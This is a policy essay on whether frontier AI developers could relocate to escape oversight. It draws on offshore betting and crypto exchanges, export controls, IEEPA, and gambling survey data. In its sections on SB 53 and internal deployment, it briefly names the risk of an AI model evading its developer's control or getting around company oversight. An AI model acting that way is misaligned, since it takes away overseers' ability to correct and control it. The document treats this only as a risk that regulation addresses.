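# Keeping AI developers under oversight when they relocate: lessons from offshore gambling and crypto

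## Background: how betting and crypto firms moved offshore

An offshore gambling firm takes online bets from people in a country where it is neither based nor licensed. Offshore crypto exchanges, which let people buy and sell digital currencies such as bitcoin, likewise serve a country's residents from abroad without permission. Both businesses need little more than servers, a website and a way to take payments. When governments began to restrict them, many firms worked from another country and kept their existing customers. Governments responded with payment bans, website blocks, prosecutions and new licensing systems, with mixed results.

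This history matters for AI because governments have started to regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and those companies could also move abroad or threaten to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, lists "regulatory arbitrage", where firms relocate to avoid stricter rules, among the problems that are harder for countries to handle without strong international coordination.

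### What moving offshore means

People use the phrase for three events that often happen together but need not.

A firm relocates when it moves its legal seat, staff, computing or operations from its home country, where it started, to a host country. Relocation alone does not put a firm beyond oversight. For example, a bookmaker with its legal seat in Gibraltar and a British licence answers to the British regulator for its British customers.

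Another is offshore service, where people in a country can use a firm that has no licence there. The firm may never have moved. Several of the poker sites that took American bets in the 2000s were never based in the United States.

Customers can also switch to a foreign firm that ignores a new rule when their current one obeys it and stops serving their country. PartyGaming, a poker company in Gibraltar, closed its tables to Americans in 2006, and many of its players went to rival sites that still accepted them. Offshore play continued even though PartyGaming had not relocated and was no longer breaking any rule.

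Whether offshore service is illegal depends on the law in the customer's country. *Uncertainties in measuring offshore gambling* (Marionneau, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2026), a review of Nordic estimates, calls a market grey where the law neither prohibits nor permits the offer, and black where the law prohibits it. In Europe, "grey-market" can also describe a firm licensed in another country in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), often Malta, while "black-market" describes a firm with no European licence. The two uses can conflict. A Maltese-licensed casino that takes Norwegian players is grey by its licence, though Norway's regulator fines offshore operators. The label also affects the statistics. When Marionneau and colleagues collected data from H2 Gambling Capital, the market-intelligence company behind most of the Nordic estimates, its figures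 left out firms from outside the EU.

In either kind of market, the customer country's regulator cannot set age checks, limit harmful product features or restrict targeted advertising on an offshore site, where people who have barred themselves from licensed gambling at home can still open an account. Many governments therefore try to steer gamblers towards licensed firms, a policy known as channelling. The usual measure of its success is the channelling rate, the share of a country's online gambling revenue that goes to firms licensed there. Analysts mostly calculate that revenue as gross gambling revenue, which is stakes minus winnings.

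The main episodes run from 2006 to 2022:

- **October 2006:** The United States enacted a law that bars gambling businesses from accepting payments for unlawful online bets.
- **2010 to 2021:** France (2010), Denmark (2012), Sweden (2019), and Germany and the Netherlands (2021) opened or widened licensing for private online betting firms.
- **November 2014:** Great Britain adopted a point-of-consumption rule, which binds any firm that serves customers in the country, wherever the firm has its base.
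- **September 2017:** China banned the sale of new crypto tokens to the public and told exchanges on its territory to close.
- **2017 to 2020:** Binance, an exchange that started in China, moved to Japan, then named Malta as its base, then said that it had no headquarters.
- **September 2021:** China declared all crypto trading business illegal, including services that foreign exchanges offer to people in China.
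- **September 2021:** FTX, another large exchange, moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to the Bahamas; it filed for bankruptcy in November 2022.

### Regulate, evade, extend

In a 2025 ProMarket article about their research, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe this kind of contest as a game between governments and companies. They write about AI, but the order of moves in their game also fits betting and crypto well.

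A government first decides whether to regulate conduct that harms its citizens. If it does, companies choose to comply or evade. If they evade, the government can tolerate it or step up enforcement, for example by claiming extraterritorial reach, the power to apply and enforce its law against conduct or firms abroad. A company that finds the result too burdensome can still leave the market.

China closed its domestic crypto exchanges in 2017. Some of them moved abroad and kept serving Chinese customers, and in 2021 China outlawed that service as well. Sweden tolerated offshore betting sites for much longer, leaving those with Maltese licences largely alone until its licensing law took effect in 2019.

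In this account, whether companies move offshore depends on cost. They comply when evasion would cost them more than compliance, or when they fear tougher rules later. Evasion persists where a government lacks the technical capacity or political will to close loopholes, especially where enforcement needs sophisticated monitoring or help from other countries. Governments can therefore make evasion more expensive, through payment blocks or prosecutions, or make compliance cheaper, by offering licences on terms that firms can accept.

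The model handles withdrawal less well. Lancieri and colleagues write that when a company leaves a country, its exit protects the country's citizens and the integrity of its rules, but the country loses access to the technology. The model leaves out customers who switch to other firms, as PartyGaming's American players did, so it misses that an exit protects people only if no worse firm takes the departing one's place.

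Once several countries regulate, they compete for firms, and companies can play one government off against another. Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible outcomes: separate national regimes that tolerate some evasion, harmonisation by treaty or mutual recognition, one powerful jurisdiction setting the standard (the "Brussels effect"), and full fragmentation, in which companies build separate products for each country or abandon some markets. They expect something close to fragmentation, with selective cooperation among allies. Their example of a country inviting firms to relocate is the United States, where an executive order of January 2025 withdrew several safety and transparency measures. The permissive host for an AI developer might therefore be a very large market that is already home to most of the leading companies, whereas Malta, Gibraltar and the Bahamas are small and the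 firms based there mostly served customers elsewhere.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the forecast. First, *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025), the full article behind the summary, draws its historical examples from competition policy, privacy law, intellectual property and cloud computing, so betting and crypto are a separate test of its model. Second, AI rules have since grown more alike than the forecast would suggest. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026, finds the same core in all of them: a written safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. They still differ over which models, companies and harms they cover, and the EU's regime is the broadest. A developer gains less by moving between countries whose rules share a core.

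### What AI oversight has to cover

Unlike a betting site, which takes money only once people bet, an AI model can do damage before it has any customers, so oversight has to cover three stages. The first is training, in which a developer uses compute (chips and data centres) to produce model weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model, so theft is a danger as soon as they exist. The second is internal deployment, in which the developer uses the model inside the company, for instance to write code or do research, without selling it. In the third, the developer may sell access to the model or publish the weights as an open-weight model that anyone can download.

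Anthropic's Mythos model shows why the earlier stages matter, because it could find software vulnerabilities before any customer could use it. According to CSIS, it could find thousands of them across major operating systems on its own, and Anthropic restricted its release in April 2026. The White House then briefly considered having the government review such models before release.

As of December 2026, the binding AI rules are European and Californian, while Washington has mostly voluntary arrangements and bills. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone, inside or outside the Union, who places an AI model on the EU market, according to the European Commission. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, and Illinois had approved another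 by June 2026, according to CSIS. A federal executive order of June 2026 provides for voluntary government access to some models for 30 days before release and rejects compulsory licensing (Akin Gump, *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*). In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). They have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, but there is no deadline for finishing the audits (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). In Congress, the FRONTIER Act has been before the House since July, and a Senate draft reported in September would impose a duty of care, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe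 models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

The three main texts take hold of a developer at different points:

| | Training | Internal deployment | Sale or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** (in force) | Exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service | Open to dispute | Applies, wherever the developer has its seat |
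| **California's SB 53** (in force) | Applies to whoever trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Large developers send the state summaries of their risk assessments, normally every three months | Developers publish a transparency report at or before release |
| **FRONTIER Act** (bill, as introduced) | The Commerce Secretary could suspend development | The Secretary could suspend internal use; large developers would report risks from it | The Secretary could suspend release; developers would publish a transparency report |

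The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers even before they sell a model. It defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained or begun to train a large enough model, and the definition mentions neither customers nor a place of business. The heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased weights and the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight. But the duties are largely planning, disclosure and reporting, and the leading companies already did much of this voluntarily, so by Lancieri and colleagues' reasoning about cost, the bill gives them little reason to leave.

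According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The bill, drafted with California's SB 53 in mind, would also stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risk.

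The European position on internal deployment is less clear. The EU AI Act's *Recital 97*, part of the preamble that guides how courts read the law, says that model obligations should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It adds that the relevant obligations should always apply to models with systemic risk, the most capable class. *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a memorandum from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, calls this an open question but argues that the Act does cover most internal use. It accepts one narrow exception, for models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research.

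Apollo Research offers four readings of the EU AI Act that would bring internal use within its scope. Each depends on something happening in the EU: the developer uses the system there, makes it available for business use on the EU market, has staff there who work with it, or sends its output there. A developer that trained and used a model entirely abroad, and kept both staff and output out of the EU, would fall outside all four. In Recital 22, which *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) quotes, the Act's drafters give preventing evasion from abroad as the reason for covering foreign providers, but the recital reaches only systems whose output the provider intends for use in the EU.

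The comparison with betting and crypto is weaker here. Betting and exchange rules mainly protect customers from rigged games, addiction, fraud and the loss of deposits. Rules against money laundering also protect other people, but they work largely through checks on customers and their payments. The customers' country can therefore act by granting or refusing market access (permission to sell there) and by putting pressure on chokepoints, which are services that a firm needs and few providers control, such as card payments.

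Many AI rules aim to prevent harm to people who never bought anything from the developer. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incidents it lists include expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. A model could begin to evade control in the developer's own data centre before it goes on sale. If that data centre is abroad and the developer sells nothing in the country at risk, refusing it market access achieves little. Most frontier developers want to sell in large markets, so the tools that worked on bookmakers and exchanges may still work on them. It has to be settled for each measure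 whether it can influence training and internal deployment or only sales.

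## Judging whether an AI developer can leave

A regulator who hears that a company may move abroad first needs to know whether it can. Betting sites and crypto exchanges usually could, because the software, payment route and licence they needed were available in many countries. Binance, for example, kept trading through all its moves. A frontier AI developer needs much more, and its home government can prevent most of what it needs from leaving the country.

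### What a developer would have to take with it

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a February 2026 essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, lists four things a company would have to move to escape the American government's leverage: chips, employees, money and intellectual property, including model weights. Customers and suppliers belong on the list too, because a developer that loses either cannot build its next model.

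Chips are the hardest asset to move. Redwood Research estimates that a frontier developer would need to take millions of them, but many belong to cloud companies that rent them to the developer. Replacing them abroad would take years. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, a policy essay from early 2026, Anton Leicht wrote that Anthropic was about to receive around a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at one American project, while Europe's whole network of public supercomputers held roughly 57,000 AI chips. The EU's planned "gigafactories" would not open before 2028.

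Model weights are files, so a developer can copy them abroad quickly. The obstacles are the law and the difficulty of keeping the copy secret, since a highly capable model that appeared abroad without a long training run would attract suspicion. Weights are also of little use to a company without the chips to run them.

Staff fall somewhere in between. Individual researchers can emigrate with their savings, but hundreds of people cannot leave unnoticed. Redwood Research doubts that their knowledge alone would be enough to compete with the companies that stayed.

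An AI developer's finances are hard to move abroad. A company that left against the US government's wishes could lose its American bank accounts and investors, as well as access to nearly all large international banks, because they want to keep doing business in the United States. Leicht adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that a move would have meant starting again on a smaller exchange while OpenAI listed first.

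Customers are the easiest part of the business to move, as they were in betting, because they reach the model over the internet and may not know where it runs. Suppliers do not move with the developer, so it has to find new ones. Few companies make advanced chips, and the United States can put pressure on all of them through the equipment and software they use. Changing the legal seat requires lawyers and takes some months.

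### The argument that American developers cannot leave

Redwood Research argues that the President could stop a departure with powers that already exist, and probably would.

The Export Administration Regulations determine which American goods and technology need a licence to leave the country. A company that ships its own chips to its own data centre abroad is exporting them, even though it sells nothing. The executive can tighten these rules without asking Congress. It can also invoke the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to freeze assets or block transactions that involve a foreign party, which could cover company funds and model weights as well as equipment. Breaking either set of rules is a crime, so the company's leaders would risk prison.

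A company could try to abandon its American assets and start again elsewhere. Redwood Research expects that the company would then lose its competitive position unless it was already far ahead. According to its essay, Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all of their AI data centres in the United States, though good figures for each developer's compute are missing. Cloud companies, banks and shipping firms would break the law if they helped the company relocate.

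The last premise is that the government has the political will to stop a developer from leaving. The White House's July 2025 plan called AI dominance a "national security imperative", and Congress has passed limits on chip sales with votes from both parties. A departure would also be front-page news for weeks. Redwood Research concludes that companies cannot credibly threaten to relocate, and that a government would find it much easier to keep a developer in the country than to nationalise it.

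### How well the premises hold

Events since February have mostly supported the premise about export rules. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of its two most capable models, Mythos and Fable, including to foreigners on its own staff (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic reported that it had to disable both models for all customers, including Americans (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). This was because it could not reliably sort users by nationality (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The department withdrew the controls on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, 2026).

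One federal department took a leading company's best models off the market for 18 days, without a vote in Congress or a hearing. A government that can do this can also forbid a company to send its weights to a new headquarters abroad. Rozenshtein thinks export law applies most clearly to weights, because they are the technology itself. A control on weights would also bar foreign employees who are not permanent residents from working with them, even in California. That would give those employees a reason to leave, so a control meant to keep a developer in the country could drive out some of its staff.

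The order's legal basis was weak in other respects. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a person who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model's weights or code, so the company has not "released" any technology. The letter also relied on a provision about military-intelligence uses in a few named countries, yet the letter applied to all foreigners. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the department withdrew it. These objections would help a developer that wanted to keep serving foreign users but would do little for one that wanted to move its weights abroad.

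Washington has since loosened its standing rules on weights and tightened those on chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November removed the Biden administration's export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). To stop a transfer of weights, Commerce would now have to send another letter or write another rule. The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers and users whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. A developer that moved its headquarters abroad could therefore need a licence to get new chips for data centres in those five countries.

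The emergency powers have more gaps. IEEPA requires a threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States, and an American company that wants to leave is not obviously such a threat. Redwood Research replies that the government and the courts have interpreted this condition broadly, and that almost any move would involve dealings with foreigners.

IEEPA also contains an exception, the Berman Amendment, that bars the President from restricting "information or informational materials" such as films and publications. *Restricting TikTok (Part I)* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) describes how the exception helped defeat President Trump's 2020 attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. The Commerce Department tried to avoid the exception by banning only services between businesses, such as app-store listings and web hosting. Two federal district courts found that this amounted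 to a ban on TikTok itself and temporarily blocked the restrictions. President Biden withdrew Trump's order in 2021, before any appeals court had ruled.

A developer could claim that its weights are informational materials. Harvard Law Review notes that one litigant has already made that argument about Fable. If a court accepted the argument, the developer might be free to send its weights abroad. It would still have no right to ship its chips, and probably none to move billions of dollars to a foreign parent company.

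The Supreme Court limited IEEPA in a different way in February 2026, when it ruled that the Act does not let the President impose tariffs. Redwood Research dismisses the ruling as irrelevant because tariffs are taxes, and the Court's reasoning supports this. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that the majority contrasted taxation with the Act's other powers, such as those to "block", "nullify" and "prohibit". The majority described these powers as ways to sanction foreigners or control "domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", which is close to what stopping a developer from leaving would involve. Three justices also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to have clear authority from Congress for steps of vast economic importance. A developer could cite that part of the opinion against a first-ever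 order to keep a whole company in the country, but it is not binding.

A company might also leave its chips where they are, move its headquarters to Europe and rent American data centres. The US government would still have power over it, as Redwood Research points out, but today's rules would not automatically cut it off. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access. The November rule covers data centres that provide large amounts of compute to others, but only where the customer has its headquarters or parent company in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. It would not cover a developer based in Paris. The government would need a new measure, and the June letter suggests that it could find one quickly.

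Political will is the hardest premise to test. The administration has allowed many chip exports, but Redwood Research argues that this doesn't show it would let a company leave, because chip sales keep profits at home and make other countries depend on American suppliers, whereas a departing company takes its profits with it and is hard to bring back. The June order supports this view, since the administration tightened its hold on Anthropic's models even after the company's relations with the Pentagon had broken down. But Rozenshtein observes that the government also had reason to end the dispute quickly, because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. A permanent freeze on a leading developer's assets would be a much larger shock.

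The argument is weakest for gradual moves. Redwood Research predicts a "substantial backlash" if a company slowly shifted its staff and data centres abroad. But this is a political forecast, and a slow shift has no single day on which a government has to react. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have made companies keep at least half of their compute in the United States, but the next administration dropped it. A developer can therefore stay where it is and put much of its new investment abroad, subject to chip licences. After several years, it might have so much abroad already that it could leave without having to move much more.

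All these powers also belong to the federal executive, so California cannot use them against a company that threatens to move to Texas, and the EU cannot use them against a developer that stops serving Europe. A White House that kept a developer at home for the sake of American dominance would not necessarily supervise it well.

### Attracting a developer one part at a time

Leicht agrees with Redwood Research about an outright move, though he would like more of the industry to be outside the United States. A week after the Pentagon announced that it would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, he argued against public offers to host the company. He reasoned that such offers give Anthropic no leverage, because the administration knows the company cannot leave, and that they would force it to refuse loudly to prove its loyalty.

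He proposes instead that allied democracies attract "a sizeable minority" of American developers' compute, business and government work. A coalition of Canada and European countries, ideally with Britain, would ask developers what they need and keep the US government informed. It could offer government contracts, investment from pension and sovereign wealth funds, fast permits for data centres and power plants, and early access to chipmaking equipment.

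The main benefit for host countries is leverage. If a developer broke a contract to supply its latest model, the host government could shut down the data centre on its territory. Several countries acting together could exert more pressure, because shutting down a tenth of the world's capacity for running models would raise prices everywhere.

A regulator could use the same leverage to enforce safety rules. But the offer also includes lower corporate taxes and exemptions from copyright and data protection law, so a host might gain that leverage by giving up some of its standards. Leicht says little about safety rules. His proposal also makes it easier for a developer to leave later, because it would not have to move the data centres it already has abroad.

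In June, while the American order was in force, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to the European Commission to urge the "strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes from the letter, which promised legal certainty, market access, capital and suitable values. Those might persuade a company to move its headquarters, but an Anthropic based in Vienna would still depend on chip and cloud suppliers that Washington can command. The United States controls about three-quarters of the world's frontier AI compute, and American companies run around 70% of Europe's cloud market, according to *You Can’t Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (Toma, 2026). Pröll's letter became public on 28 June, and two days later the Commerce Department lifted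 the order that had prompted it.

Singapore has had more success by asking AI developers for less. In 2026, OpenAI committed 300 million Singapore dollars (about $234 million) to the country's AI industry and announced its first applied AI lab outside the United States there. Google DeepMind also set up a lab, and Anthropic advertised jobs in finance, product support and economic research, according to The Executive Brief's *Singapore courts OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic*. Much of this work consists of selling models and adapting them for customers in Asia, so decisions about training remain in the United States. The June order barred foreign staff in Singapore from using Anthropic's best models, which shows how exposed such an office is to US restrictions. Still, the investments went ahead with no reported attempt by Washington to stop them, which is evidence that gradual expansion is possible.

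### How China kept hold of companies with foreign seats

In mid-2025 Manus, a start-up founded in China that makes an AI agent, and its parent company, Butterfly Effect, moved their global headquarters to Singapore, partly to avoid scrutiny from Western regulators and partly to reach foreign investors. In December Manus agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion. The Chinese government moved to block the sale, and in April 2026 ordered the companies to undo it.

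The Executive Brief attributes Beijing's jurisdiction to the operations that Manus still had in China. Sebastian Wiendieck, a lawyer who works on Chinese cases, took a broader view, saying that regulators had "looked straight through the Singapore holding structure" to the technology's Chinese origin. The difference matters to anyone who wants to copy the approach, because if Beijing's power came from staff and assets in China, a company could escape it by moving those too. If Chinese origin is enough, a company founded there could never fully escape, at least while its founders have family, property or business in the country.

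Manus did leave, however. Beijing let it move its headquarters to Singapore and intervened only when an American company tried to buy the business. Beijing was protecting Chinese ownership of a technology, and the case doesn't show that it could have enforced safety rules on the Singapore company's daily work.

China has since made foreign holding companies less attractive, even for firms that never moved their operations. Many Chinese technology firms have a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which makes it easier to raise money from foreign investors. After the Manus sale, China's securities regulator signalled that such firms would find it harder to list their shares. Three AI companies, Moonshot AI, StepFun and DeepRoute.ai, are now reportedly considering or pursuing a return to Chinese holding companies, even though this will make foreign investment harder to attract. According to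 TokenFeed's summary of reporting by The Information, StepFun has begun to dissolve its foreign structure, which takes six to twelve months.

In both cases the home country relied on something the company still needed from it. Manus needed people and technology in China, and the others needed a stock-market listing. A home country that provided neither would have much less leverage, as China did with Binance.

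### What companies did after threatening to leave

Threats to leave are much more common than departures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in London in May 2023 that the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act and would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. OpenAI announced an office in Dublin that September, and in 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

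In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to have safety plans and a way to shut the models down. OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, replied that the warning made no sense because the bill would also apply to companies headquartered outside California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, then signed the lighter SB 53 a year later. OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in San Francisco.

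The warning may still have had some effect. In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models, but he also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A threat can weaken a law even if the company cannot carry it out, which is a good reason to find out before negotiating whether it can.

Crypto firms could leave more easily, but the largest American exchange stayed. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of Coinbase, said in April 2023 that the company might relocate if American rules did not become clearer. In May, Coinbase opened a second exchange, in Bermuda, for customers outside the United States. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued Coinbase in June, and the company stayed in the United States and fought the case until the agency dropped it in February 2025. Bittrex, a smaller exchange, closed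 its American business in the spring of 2023, while a sister company in Liechtenstein kept operating for some months.

These are a few well-known cases, and companies may also make threats that succeed and never become public. The cases still suggest what to watch for. Coinbase never moved its main business, but it set up operations abroad that would have made a later move easier. For an AI developer, the equivalent signs would be chip orders for foreign data centres, transfers of senior researchers abroad and new agreements with foreign investors.

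### An assessment for one company

A regulator can use the table below to rate a single developer, writing "easy", "slow" or "blocked" in the last column. The regulator should not average the ratings, because one blocked item is enough to keep the company in place if the company cannot do without it. For each item rated "blocked", the regulator should also name the government that can block it. If that government is not the regulator's own, the regulator should find out whether it would act.

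| What must move | What to find out | Easier to move if | Harder to move if | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Share of compute in the home country, both in use and on order, and who owns it | Most new capacity is abroad and would stay available after a move | Most capacity is at home, or chip licences depend on where the headquarters is | |
| **Weights** | Where the company keeps copies, and which laws restrict a transfer | The company already runs its best models abroad, or has published the weights | The home government can require a licence at short notice | |
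| **Staff** | Where the people who could train the next model work, and their nationalities | A complete research team already works abroad | The key people are at home and have reasons to stay | |
| **Money** | Who will pay for the next two years of compute, and any planned share listing | Foreign investors and banks could cover the cost | The company depends on home investors, or on banks that need access to the home market | |
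| **Customers** | Share of revenue by country, and large government contracts | Customers buy online and could keep doing so | Big contracts require a local seat or security clearance | |
| **Suppliers** | Chipmakers and cloud companies, and which governments can direct them | Substitutes exist outside the home country's reach | Every substitute relies on the home country's technology | |
| **Legal seat** | Where the parent company has its registration, and which duties depend on it | Only paperwork and tax are at stake | Licences, contracts or a listing depend on the seat | |

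## What happened to customers when firms moved offshore

Most gamblers did not use offshore firms when their governments restricted betting, and most of those who did also kept using licensed firms. The offshore customers were mainly younger men who gambled often, and many had gambling problems. In crypto, Chinese residents kept trading on a large scale after two bans, and customers of FTX, an exchange in the Bahamas, waited more than two years for their money.

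### Who used offshore sites

Norway has an unusually long record of what gamblers do when a government takes away a popular product. In 2001 the country had about 19,000 slot machines, many in shopping centres, grocery stores and bus stations. The government removed them in mid-2007. From 2009 the state-owned company Norsk Tipping introduced about a fifth as many machines, which required a player card and capped losses.

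*Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021) combined telephone surveys of 28,251 people from 2005 to 2018. The table gives the estimated share of Norwegians who had gambled in each way at least once in the past year.

| | 2005–2007 | 2008–2013 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Any gambling** | 82.1% | 76.3% | 72.7% |
| **Slot machines and their replacements** | 18.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
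| **Foreign websites** | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| **Online casino, bingo and scratch games, Norwegian or foreign** | 0.7% | 1.6% | 5.6% |

Slot-machine use fell by about 17 percentage points after the ban, while use of foreign sites rose by 0.6 points. Even if every additional foreign-site user had switched from slot machines, only about one in 29 of the people who gave up the machines would have moved to a foreign site. In the researchers' basic model, the rise in foreign-site use was too small to distinguish from chance. Using a more detailed version, they found an increase between the first two periods, with the fastest growth from 2005 to 2007.

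In 2014 Norsk Tipping began to offer online casino games, bingo and scratch cards with compulsory loss limits. Use of such games more than tripled, yet foreign sites gained almost no users, even though their owners were spending much more on television advertising aimed at Norwegians. Engebø and colleagues think the licensed games attracted some of the demand. But Norway was also restricting payments and advertising for foreign sites at the time, and nobody can tell from the survey data which measure had more effect. Engebø and colleagues also cite a smaller study that followed one group of people from 2013 to 2015. Half of those who had played online casino or bingo games in 2013 had stopped by 2015, and half of the rest were using the new Norwegian games.

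The surveys count people, not money, so they would miss a small group that moved large sums abroad. Response rates were also low, at 10% in June 2010 and 4% for an identical survey in June 2020. Slot-machine players had to look for a replacement when they lost the machines, whereas someone who already bets online with a firm that moves abroad can carry on as before. The Norwegian figures therefore probably understate how many customers stay with a firm that relocates.

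In mainland Finland, the state-owned company Veikkaus had a monopoly, but residents could legally use other sites. *Gambling Motives and Offshore Gambling* (Hagfors, Oksanen and Salonen, 2023) analysed a 2019 telephone survey that included 1,422 adults who had gambled online in the past year. Of these, 214 (15%) had used offshore sites, which in this study included the separate monopoly in Finland's Åland Islands. Men made up 83% of the offshore group and 59% of the others. Almost half of the offshore group was under 30, compared with 15% of those who used only Veikkaus. Fewer than five people in the whole sample gambled only offshore.

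The British pattern is similar. The Gambling Commission (2025), Britain's regulator, found that users of illegal sites were more likely to be men, to be aged 18 to 24 and to gamble often. In October 2026 it published a study of bank records from people who had agreed to share them. Tupikova (2026) reports that the study identified 3,426 payments to illegal operators, and that most of the people who made them kept gambling with licensed firms. *UKGC Study* (2026), an article on the news site gambling.com, reports that 91% of those who paid illegal operators repeatedly also used licensed ones.

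Bank records have an advantage over surveys because they do not depend on what people remember or admit. But people who hide their gambling are probably less willing to share their bank data, and bets paid for in crypto would not show up as payments to a betting site, so the study may miss some of the heaviest users.

Because offshore customers often use licensed sites too, a regulator can still reach most of them through their licensed accounts and their banks. This overlap also means that an offshore site can harm customers who stay in the licensed market. *Illegal Gambling Taskforce*, a law-firm post (Fung, 2026), reports that the Commission considers illegal gambling low and stable across the British population. The Commission identified about 1,000 illegal websites between May 2024 and July 2025 but saw no overall increase in their use (SBC News, 2025).

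### Why they went

When interviewers asked the 214 Finnish offshore gamblers why they gambled offshore, 76% mentioned the games themselves: a wider choice, bigger payouts or faster play. About a third (34%) mentioned bonuses or a site that was easier to use, and 19% gave reasons such as curiosity or passing the time. Only 5% mentioned advertising, though people may not notice how much it influences them. Seven percent gave answers that Hagfors and colleagues grouped under "responsibility". Some of them went offshore because Veikkaus used consumer-protection tools, and a few because they objected to its monopoly.

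Licensed firms can match some of these attractions, such as quick payment of winnings and a good website, but they cannot offer faster games or higher limits where the rules forbid them. If a regulator loosens those rules to win customers back, it gives up some of the protection that made licensing worthwhile.

The British research found more people who were trying to avoid a safeguard. *Gambling Commission* (2026), another gambling.com article, lists among the main reasons for using illegal sites a wish to find sites outside GamStop and unease about data checks. GamStop is the national scheme through which people bar themselves from all licensed gambling sites. SBC News also lists better odds, payment in crypto and weak identity checks as reasons. Other users had not set out to avoid anything. The Gambling Commission describes four broad groups of users, who differ in how they reached the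 sites and how aware they are that the sites are illegal.

The gambling industry often argues that stricter checks push customers abroad. In April 2026 the Commission rejected the claim that its planned financial risk assessments were doing this, because the assessments had not yet started, James Frudd reported on the same law firm's blog. In a pilot, fewer than 3% of customer accounts would have triggered an assessment, and about 97% of those assessments needed nothing from the customer. But licensed firms already run their own checks, and some ask for documents they may not need. People can be wary of those checks, or of checks they have only read about.

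Some customers will pay more for regulation. Kahlil Philander and Bradley Wimmer showed each of 783 online poker players in the United States and Canada eight pairs of imaginary poker sites, which differed in five features, and used the players' choices to calculate how much each feature was worth to them. On average, players would pay an extra $1.83 an hour for a site under government regulation, according to Slabczynski, who reviewed the study. Players at the lowest stakes would pay $0.88 and those at middle stakes $5.35. They had reason to care about regulation because a federal shutdown of the biggest poker sites in 2011 had put many players' deposits at risk.

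Despite these averages, some low-stakes players who expected regulation to bring higher taxes would pay to use an unregulated site. The sample also contained too many high-stakes players, so the true average is probably lower than $1.83. And people often say they would pay for things that they don't buy when the money is real. The study suggests that licensed sites can cost slightly more than offshore ones and still compete, but the margin is small for low-stakes players.

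### What it cost gamblers

Researchers usually measure harm with the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a nine-question survey scored from 0 to 27. A score of 8 or more is the usual threshold for problem gambling. In Finland, the average score was 1.88 among offshore gamblers and 0.24 among the rest. The offshore group spent €58.40 a week on gambling, compared with €8.41 for the rest. *UKGC Study* reports that 45% scored 8 or more in the British bank-data study.

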